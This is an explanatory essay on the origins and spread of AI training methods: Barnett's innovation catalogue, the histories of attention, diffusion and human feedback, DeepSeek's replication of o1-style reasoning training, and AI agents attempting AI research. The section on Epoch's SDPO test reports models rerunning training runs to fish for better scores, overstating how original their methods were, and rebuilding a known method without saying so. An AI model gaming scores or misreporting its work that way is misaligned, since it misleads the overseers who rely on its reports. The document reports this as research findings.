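*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever-larger models and looking for methods to suit them. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found methods that get more out of small models. If this explanation is right, the history of language models is poor evidence about how much a small group like the one Byrnes imagines could achieve, because few people with the necessary skill have had a reason to look for such methods.

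## Where the ideas behind today's models came from

People's beliefs about who will find the next breakthrough often rest on who they think found the earlier ones. The most useful record of those earlier discoveries is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. The list gives each innovation's date, the sector and country of its inventors, and, where the original paper gave enough detail, the compute used in that paper.

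Companies developed 29 of the 36 innovations, and universities developed the other seven. The university contributions include byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens; AdamW, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training; and FlashAttention, a faster way of running the Transformer's central operation on a chip.

Most of the 29 ideas came from outside the three companies that people usually expect to find the next breakthrough. Google and DeepMind produced seven, Meta six, DeepSeek five, and Nvidia and Microsoft three each. OpenAI produced one, a way of training a model to fill a gap in the middle of a text, and Anthropic produced none. Four smaller companies produced one each. One of them, the Chinese chatbot company Zhuiyi, devised the method that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use to represent word order.

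### Biases in the catalogue

These numbers understate what OpenAI and Anthropic have found. Barnett could list only what the developers of open models had described, so methods that companies use privately are missing. The catalogue also leaves out everything after pretraining, including learning from human feedback and reasoning training. It is biased towards Meta and DeepSeek, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek made five of the 17 innovations listed for its own model.

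Crediting one paper for each idea hides earlier work. Barnett credits byte-pair encoding to a 2015 paper from the University of Edinburgh, but the programmer Philip Gage had published the procedure in 1994 as a way to compress files. DeepSeek gets credit for its version of mixture-of-experts, a design that Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues had proposed in 1991.

The labels also oversimplify papers that companies and universities wrote together. Barnett counts LLM.int8(), a way of running models with less precise numbers, as industry work, although its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Barnett counts a study of how to select training text as academic, although Apple researchers took part. Such papers appear under both labels, so relabelling them would probably still leave companies with a clear majority.

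The catalogue gives every innovation equal weight. Weighting them by the compute they saved would probably raise the companies' share, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains came from Google's Transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla correction. An earlier catalogue of 26 language-model innovations, in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), can't settle the question because it excluded ideas whose authors all worked at universities.

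### How much compute the inventions took

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these are ways of doing the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that the result would be the same. Five of the nine still used more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100s, and one used the equivalent of about 480.

The median for the other 27 was about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach that median in ten days. They could repeat all the experiments reported in the Transformer paper, about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in three and a half hours.

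Barnett concludes that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and that capping total operations at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have had a similar effect. On this evidence, export controls on chips are unlikely to stop a rival country from inventing new methods.

The figure for eight H100s is uncertain because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware estimate. Of those 23, 14 fall within the limit. Ten of the 12 innovations that used more than 10²² FLOP have no hardware estimate, and these are the ones most likely to have needed many chips. Eight H100s could eventually do the same number of operations, but they would need about 18 months to run the experiments behind multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving design.

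The figure also fits older innovations better than recent ones. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight entries from 2024 used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about eight months on eight H100s. Part of that growth may have occurred because researchers had more compute available, not because they needed more. Barnett found that people with more hardware ran larger experiments, and suggests that researchers with less would stop unpromising ones sooner.

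On the other hand, published papers leave out most failed experiments, and some leave out the large tests that persuaded developers to adopt a method. The catalogue therefore lists the compute used for the reported invention, which can be far less than the compute needed to find it and be sure that it works.

### From attention to GPT

The catalogue dates the Transformer to June 2017 and credits it to Google. Its main component, attention, was almost three years older. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at the University of Montreal, were trying to improve machine translation. Existing networks squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. The Montreal system kept a separate list hᵢ for each word of the original. Before writing each word of the translation, it gave every original word a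 relevance score eᵢ, turned the scores into weights, and took a weighted sum:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), context = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

If two words scored 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the translation would draw mainly on the first word. Alex Graves at the University of Toronto had already used a related mechanism in 2013 to generate handwriting.

The Montreal system still read the sentence in order. Google's researchers removed that step and used attention to relate the words to each other, which let a chip process all the words of a training sentence at once. They trained their models on a single machine with eight graphics processors and tested them mainly on translation. Those results did not show that the same design could write essays or computer code.

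In June 2018, OpenAI trained the first GPT, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, and then adapted it to other language tasks. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters and nearly 8,000 times as much training compute as all the experiments reported in the Transformer paper. Google had invented the Transformer and, by Cottier's account, could have built a model like GPT-3 first, but did not see how useful it would be.

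### Diffusion models for images

Diffusion models began at universities and stayed there for longer. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Stanford, and three colleagues borrowed an idea from the physics of gases. They added random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise remained, and trained a network to reverse each step. The network could then turn pure noise into a new picture. The method worked on small images, but a rival technique made sharper ones, and few people followed up on the 2015 work.

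In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, made the method competitive. In their notation, slightly simplified, the noisy picture at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When aₜ is 0.25, for example, the original contributes half its strength and the noise 87% of its own. The network sees xₜ and has to guess ε. This simple training goal produced convincing faces and bedrooms.

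Companies then scaled the method up. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which made detailed pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and Google announced a similar system in May. In August Stability AI, a start-up that had paid for the computing, released Stable Diffusion with a university group in Munich and the company Runway. Its design came largely from the university group, which had found that running diffusion on a compressed version of each picture took much less compute. A leading laboratory was the first to demonstrate the method at scale, but a small company and a university group followed only four months later.

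### Learning from human feedback

The third line of work is the oldest. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin described a program that learned Tetris from a person who watched it and signalled approval or disapproval. In 2011 two university groups, one in France and one in Germany, separately published ways to learn from comparisons instead, because people find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score each one.

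Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, combined comparisons with large neural networks in June 2017. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the formula for this prediction in 1952. Reinforcement learning then trained the program to earn high scores from the reward model. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code.

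OpenAI applied the method to language models from 2019, first to the style of short passages and then to summaries. The InstructGPT results of January 2022 convinced the industry. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way.

### Which stage gives warning

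The answer to "who originated it?" depends on the stage:

| Method | First statement | Convincing small demonstration | Demonstration at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | University of Montreal, 2014 | Google, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Diffusion | Stanford, 2015 | Berkeley, 2020 | OpenAI, 2022 |
| Human feedback | University of Texas, 2008 | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI, 2022 |

All three successes came from universities if credit goes to whoever first stated the idea, but from OpenAI if it goes to whoever demonstrated it at scale. This explains part of the disagreement over whether the next paradigm will come from outsiders or a leading laboratory, since the two sides may be predicting different events. However, three famous successes are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them began when companies published much more than they do now.

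The first statement of an idea is nearly useless as a warning. It came five to 14 years before the demonstration at scale, but it looked like many other proposals that led nowhere. As an invented example, suppose an official follows 500 promising papers, of which five will turn out to matter. All five pass a small test, but so do a fifth of the others, which leaves 104 candidates. The chance that a random pick is important has risen only from 1% to 5%. If a large test then eliminates 98% of the false candidates, about seven candidates remain and the chance rises to 71%.

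Only a rich developer can test whether an idea works at scale, and it can keep the result secret, so watching universities for new ideas would not reveal which ones pass. Small demonstrations give an earlier but weaker warning. Anyone who took the Berkeley results seriously in June 2020 had nearly two years' warning of DALL·E 2, and the 2017 work on human feedback gave more than four years' warning. If companies now run the small demonstrations in private too, outsiders will lose this warning.

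### Building a model and inventing a method

Companies look even more dominant in counts of finished models than in Barnett's catalogue. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one without a company's help, and five were collaborations. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

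The figure measures who can afford to train and release models. Epoch AI, which compiles the list, includes a model if it advances the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations, among other criteria. The list counts models rather than methods, so FlashAttention could speed up half the models on it without adding one to the academic total. A company that releases five qualifying models based on the same method adds five to the industry total.

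Llama 3 counts as the work of one company, but it used 24 of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Meta's researchers devised four of these, universities six, and other companies 14. The 91.6% figure is better evidence about who will demonstrate the next method at scale than about who will think of it.

### AI systems as a source of ideas

AI systems may come to invent training methods themselves. They are already good at improving results that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including training a model of GPT-2's ability as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions.

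AI models can score well on research and engineering tasks without new ideas. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models 36 such tasks. Each task came with a working but inefficient program, which the models had two to 12 hours to improve. Each model attempted each task three times. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three counted as novel. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques.

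In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI directly examined whether AI models could invent a training method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, without internet access, to find a training method that beat a strong existing one.

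On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their reports, both models overstated how original and useful their methods were.

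Newer models that had probably read about SDPO did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing an idea is still an obstacle, as is coming up with one. One method is a narrow basis for judging inventiveness, but a trailing developer that stole a recipe evidently could not yet rely entirely on an AI system to use it.

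Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. It had six days, $3,000 per paper to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors graded its two papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of two and one out of six.

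The agent's judgement seems to have been a bigger problem than its imagination. It proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, and one of its papers scored three out of four for originality. But it dismissed its hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours. It finished both projects with more than half the money for the model unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The sample was only two papers. The graders also knew an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach.

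It is also unclear how much this limits a company that wants AI to speed up its research. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the study's authors, leaves open whether AI needs to do open-ended research before it can improve itself. Many improvements to language models have been small, and AI agents could find such improvements by optimising a score. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. OpenAI was more cautious about its own models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

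These results may already be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities were also getting harder to measure. Invention is particularly hard to test because each new model's training data includes more of the methods that testers might ask it to rediscover.

A company with a stronger unreleased model can avoid this difficulty by removing its own secret methods from the training data and asking the model to find them. The company can then learn how inventive the model is before anyone else can test it. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from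 companies".

Companies have already used AI's inventions privately. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose and improve algorithms. It disclosed that one of the system's discoveries, a rule for assigning jobs to computers, had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. The rule recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The saving was too small to be a breakthrough, but outsiders had no way to notice it.

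A low rate of invention might not slow such a company for long. The evaluation by Li, Yang and colleagues cost about $100,000 in model use, or roughly $33,000 for each novel solution. Novel solutions are not necessarily important, and the company would still have to find out which ones worked at scale. But it could pay for thousands of attempts and test the best on its own computers. If its model could also rediscover the company's existing secrets, a rival's model of similar ability might soon find them too.

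## How reasoning-model training became public

Reasoning training is the best-documented recent case of a secret AI method becoming public. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that the method worked but kept most of the details secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a recipe. It is harder to say how long the secret lasted, because journalists had reported on OpenAI's project earlier and researchers had already published several parts of the method.

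### The published ingredients

In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues at Stanford and Google described the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. They had a language model write out its reasoning for a set of problems, trained it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. When the model failed a problem, they told it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. On a test of common sense, a model with six billion parameters trained this way did about as well as one 30 times larger.

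For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023, OpenAI had people judge about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a second model to imitate their judgements. OpenAI used that model to choose among many attempts at each problem, and solved 78% of a sample of competition problems. Judging each step worked better than judging only the final answer.

In February 2024 DeepSeek published the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that R1 later used. GRPO modestly raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

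By early 2024, anyone who had read all three papers knew most of the parts of reasoning training. But nobody had publicly shown how much a large model would improve if it were trained this way for thousands of steps, with no limit on the length of its written reasoning.

### From rumour to recipe

The first public sign of OpenAI's project came from the press. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough, although it could only solve primary-school mathematics problems. On 12 July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and one source compared its method to STaR. That comparison pointed competitors to a public paper two months before OpenAI released anything from the project.

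OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the model scored 44.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. The older GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and o1, a better version that customers could not yet use, scored 74.4%. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, that the model had learned to correct its own mistakes, and that accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more thinking time. It published a few examples of o1-preview's working but hid the working from users, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

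DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November 2024. The model showed users its reasoning, and DeepSeek reported that it scored 52.5% on the same exam. DeepSeek did not yet explain how it had trained the model.

A day later the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released Tülu 3 with its data and code. In the last stage of training, Ai2 rewarded the model for answers that a program verified as correct, which is also the central idea of R1. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, wrote that his team normally ran this stage for hundreds of steps, while DeepSeek ran it for thousands. He also suspected that Tülu 3's earlier training had biased it toward short answers, and that further training would have to undo this bias before the model could reason at length.

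Alibaba released a reasoning model at the end of November, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model with a paper on its training. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day, also with a paper. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes how both models learned to improve their reasoning through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for o1.

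### How long the secret lasted

OpenAI has not said when its method first worked, so outsiders can't date the start of the concealment period. If Q* was an early version of the method, as the second Reuters story implies, that version was working by 22 November 2023. The table lists that date as the latest possible start.

| First public sign | Concealment period | Lag to R1-Lite-Preview | Lag to R1 |
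|---|---|---|---|
| Q* report, 22 November 2023 | unknown | 12.0 months | 14.0 months |
| Strawberry report, 12 July 2024 | at least 7.7 months | 4.3 months | 6.3 months |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | at least 9.7 months | 2.3 months | 4.3 months |

The replication lag therefore ranges from ten weeks to 14 months, depending on which event counts as the first sign. Choosing a later event lengthens the concealment period and shortens the lag by the same amount. The two periods together, from OpenAI's first success to R1, lasted at least 14 months.

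The replication lag is best measured from the release of o1-preview, because the earlier press reports did not show that the method worked well in a large model. R1-Lite-Preview was a working equivalent and came out 2.3 months later, so that was the lag. The public had a recipe and a model that matched the full o1 4.3 months after o1-preview's release.

The capability lag is also ambiguous. R1 passed o1's 74.4% score 130 days after OpenAI announced the model. But customers could not use the full o1 until 5 December 2024, only 46 days before R1 came out.

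### Learning from checked answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues describe two models. R1-Zero is the simpler one. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and trained it by repeating these steps:

1. The model receives a question that has a known answer or a set of tests, with an instruction to write its working first and its answer afterwards.
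2. It makes several separate attempts at the question.
3. A program checks each attempt, comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running computer code on test cases. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. A separate reward encourages the model to keep to the required format.
4. GRPO compares the attempts with one another and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely.

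In R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek graded the model's answers but not the reasoning that led to them. The training used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, and 37,000 science and logic questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct.

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

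Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If seven of the eight had been correct, each would have earned only +0.38. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model more than a routine success on an easy one.

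To limit how far one update can move the model, GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing attempt i, divided by the probability under the model that originally wrote it. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt's contribution to the total stops growing once the attempt has become 20% more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Because training ran for thousands of steps, DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference copy with the latest model.

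An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the model may later revise its answer. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's test on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly matched it with that setting at 1. A competitor who tried PPO with the default might have wrongly concluded that the whole approach failed.

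The method also needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if every attempt is wrong, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts per question, the chance of at least one success is 15% for a model that is right 1% of the time and 81% for one that is right 10% of the time.

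DeepSeek's early trials fit this explanation. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved a great deal. A laboratory that tested the idea only on small models could have missed this improvement.

During training, R1-Zero began using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning to check its work. Kambhampati is more cautious, because the reward depends only on the final answer and reinforces every token that led to it, including false starts.

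### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. DeepSeek used it to help produce R1, which it trained from the same base model in four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. Most came from R1-Zero's correct attempts, which people and another DeepSeek model had tidied up.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
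3. It had the resulting model write many more solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time mixing reasoning problems with ordinary requests. Two reward models scored the answers to the ordinary requests for helpfulness and harmlessness.

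DeepSeek introduced the reward models last because a language model can learn to exploit them. In one of its experiments, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, adds that the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust enough for this kind of training.

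The AIME score was 59.0% after the first stage, 74.0% after the second, 78.1% after the third and 79.8% at the end. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the extra work therefore made the model more useful without making it much better at mathematics. On a test of following formatting instructions, for example, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%.

### R1 beside o1

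| Model | Published | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| o1, first reported score | September 2024 | 74.4% |
| R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 52.5% |
| o1, December version | December 2024 | 79.2% |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 77.9% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% |

The score for R1-Zero comes from the revised paper. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported 71.0%, which was still far above o1-preview.

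R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points over o1 is too small to mean anything. The 2024 exam has 30 questions across two papers, so the lead is less than a fifth of a question. DeepSeek also took o1's score from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service was hard to use from mainland China.

The questions had been public for almost a year, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters could not remove reworded copies from the training data. The 2025 mathematics exam is a fairer test because students sat it in February, after R1's release. R1 nearly matched o1 on it, averaging 11.3 correct answers out of 15 to o1's 12.0. OpenAI's model also did slightly better on doctoral-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%, and on one of two tests of practical programming.

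OpenAI had already announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, and Lambert thought the company probably still had a technical lead.

### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek revealed the cost of R1's training eight months later, on 17 September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The total was $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and producing fine-tuning examples took 5,000.

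The reported cost of reasoning training covers only the successful runs. It excludes pilot runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, wages, and work on methods that failed. It also excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Reasoning training added only about 5% to that.

DeepSeek also reported two methods that had failed. It tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, as OpenAI had in 2023, but found it hard to define a step or decide whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. It also tried the kind of tree search that DeepMind's Go programs used, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Both methods were common guesses about how o1 worked, so the report saved competitors the expense of testing them, although DeepSeek cautioned that others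 might still make them work.

The final runs were quick and cheap for a company that already had a strong base model. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80, less than 12 days in total. These figures are consistent with Amodei's estimate that early reasoning training could produce huge gains for about $1 million.

### The copies

Most people did not need to repeat DeepSeek's training, because they could download R1 and its licence let them train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek demonstrated this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. The resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. This worked better than reinforcement learning, which brought the same base model to only 47.0%.

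Other groups set out to reproduce the method. The cheapest well-known attempt was TinyZero, which researchers at Berkeley announced four days after R1's release. They trained a model with three billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try a combination, check it and revise it, and the computing cost less than $30. TinyZero reproduced the basic effect on one narrow task but was far from a reproduction of R1.

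DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, came out in February 2025 and cost about $4,500. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from about 29% to 43%, close to o1-preview's score. But it started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so it did not show that someone could reach that score without DeepSeek's help.

The most informative attempt was DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, in March 2025. The team started from the same Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained to 47%. With ordinary GRPO they reached only 30%, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. After several changes they reached 50% in about half as many training steps as DeepSeek. One change was to discard questions on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. Even a well-equipped team needed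 about two months to turn the published recipe into one that worked.

The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* summarises a review of the replication studies from the first few months. The reviewers found that a few thousand carefully checked examples could make small models much better at reasoning, while millions of poorly filtered ones helped little. They also noted that PPO and GRPO were older than R1. Getting good data was evidently a bigger obstacle than knowing which algorithm to use.

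DeepSeek did not release that data. It released the parameters of R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models, and code for running them, but not the training questions or the full training code. The revised paper announces a public release of the data but has a placeholder instead of the address. Lambert also wanted to know how DeepSeek had scaled the different rewards and organised its computers.

Even the published steps can cause confusion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the third stage as continuing from the second stage's model, while DeepSeek's paper describes starting again from the base model, so somebody following the survey would have trained a different model.

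### How DeepSeek got there

DeepSeek could have found the method independently, looked for it because o1 had shown that it was possible, or learned it by training on OpenAI's outputs. These explanations can each be partly true.

DeepSeek's earlier work supports the view that it discovered the method independently. It had published GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI with no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

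A smaller experiment in DeepSeek's paper is weak evidence that the company had a small version of the method working before OpenAI announced its own. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The paper's wording leaves open whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out or ran it later on a model from before o1. The stated purpose was to make sure that the model had never seen a reasoning model's working, which depended only on the model's age and not on when the experiment took place.

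News of o1 almost certainly helped competitors develop their own reasoning models. OpenAI had disclosed the general approach and shown that results kept improving with more compute, which gave competitors a reason to try long training runs on their largest models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot AI all announced reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. The timing suggests that they were responding to o1, though their base models had also become good enough at about the same time. DeepSeek still had to do some research of its own, including trying step-by-step rewards and tree search.

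DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after o1-preview, which was enough time for several training runs as long as R1-Zero's. A company with the algorithm, the chips and a strong base model could have started its main effort after OpenAI's announcement, so the short interval doesn't show how much DeepSeek had done before September.

In January 2025, the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It conceded that V3-Base had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such text in the last phase of the base model's training.

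If DeepSeek's dates are right, the web pages cannot explain R1's long reasoning. V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected it later through ordinary use of the product. The pages could still have contained worked solutions from GPT-4, which may have made V3-Base more likely to solve problems correctly. The article in Science News raises this possibility, which matters because reinforcement learning depends on the base model's occasional successes.

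The denial to the referees was also narrow, covering only reasoning examples. About 200,000 of the examples in R1's third stage concerned other tasks, and DeepSeek took many of them from the data for its earlier assistant. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from a research centre that assesses AI developers' openness, records that DeepSeek also licenses proprietary data from outside suppliers. Outsiders can't inspect any of this material, so they can't rule out that some of it came from OpenAI's models.

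Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure about DeepSeek's data. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications support his view of the method, but they can't establish whether DeepSeek itself used such examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial as convincing as any publication could make it.

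Most likely, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and much of the skill, and decided to use them on a much larger scale because of o1. OpenAI's outputs may have improved the base model, but R1 probably didn't learn to reason by copying them. If so, OpenAI did little to slow DeepSeek down by hiding o1's reasoning, and could have delayed it more by not announcing o1.

### How far the case generalises

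Lambert concluded from R1 that new technical recipes do not usually give a company a lasting advantage, because a proof of concept or a leak spreads the knowledge. The case fits that rule, but o1's method was unusually easy to uncover. Customers could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering, and OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as the cause. The central idea of rewarding answers that a program can check is simple, and a competitor with a good base model could test it in days.

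The ten weeks between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview would be a poor guide to how long other developers would take to replicate a method that only made training cheaper, or one that worked only after months of training on a company's largest computers.

Followers also benefited from research that OpenAI and others had published. STaR showed that a model could learn from its own correct answers, PPO had been public since 2017, and DeepSeek had published GRPO. The followers still had to combine these methods and scale them up. Even after DeepSeek published its recipe, the DAPO team needed about two months to fill in the details. If the next breakthrough depends on several earlier results that a laboratory has also kept secret, its competitors will have to find those results first.

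## How far followers lag behind the leaders

Outsiders can rarely date the spread of a method as precisely as they can for reasoning training. But they have test scores for hundreds of models, so most estimates of how fast followers catch up measure lags in capability. Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test.

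### Calculating a lag

The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the usual formula:

gap = D − T,

where D is the date an open-weight model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had at least the same score.

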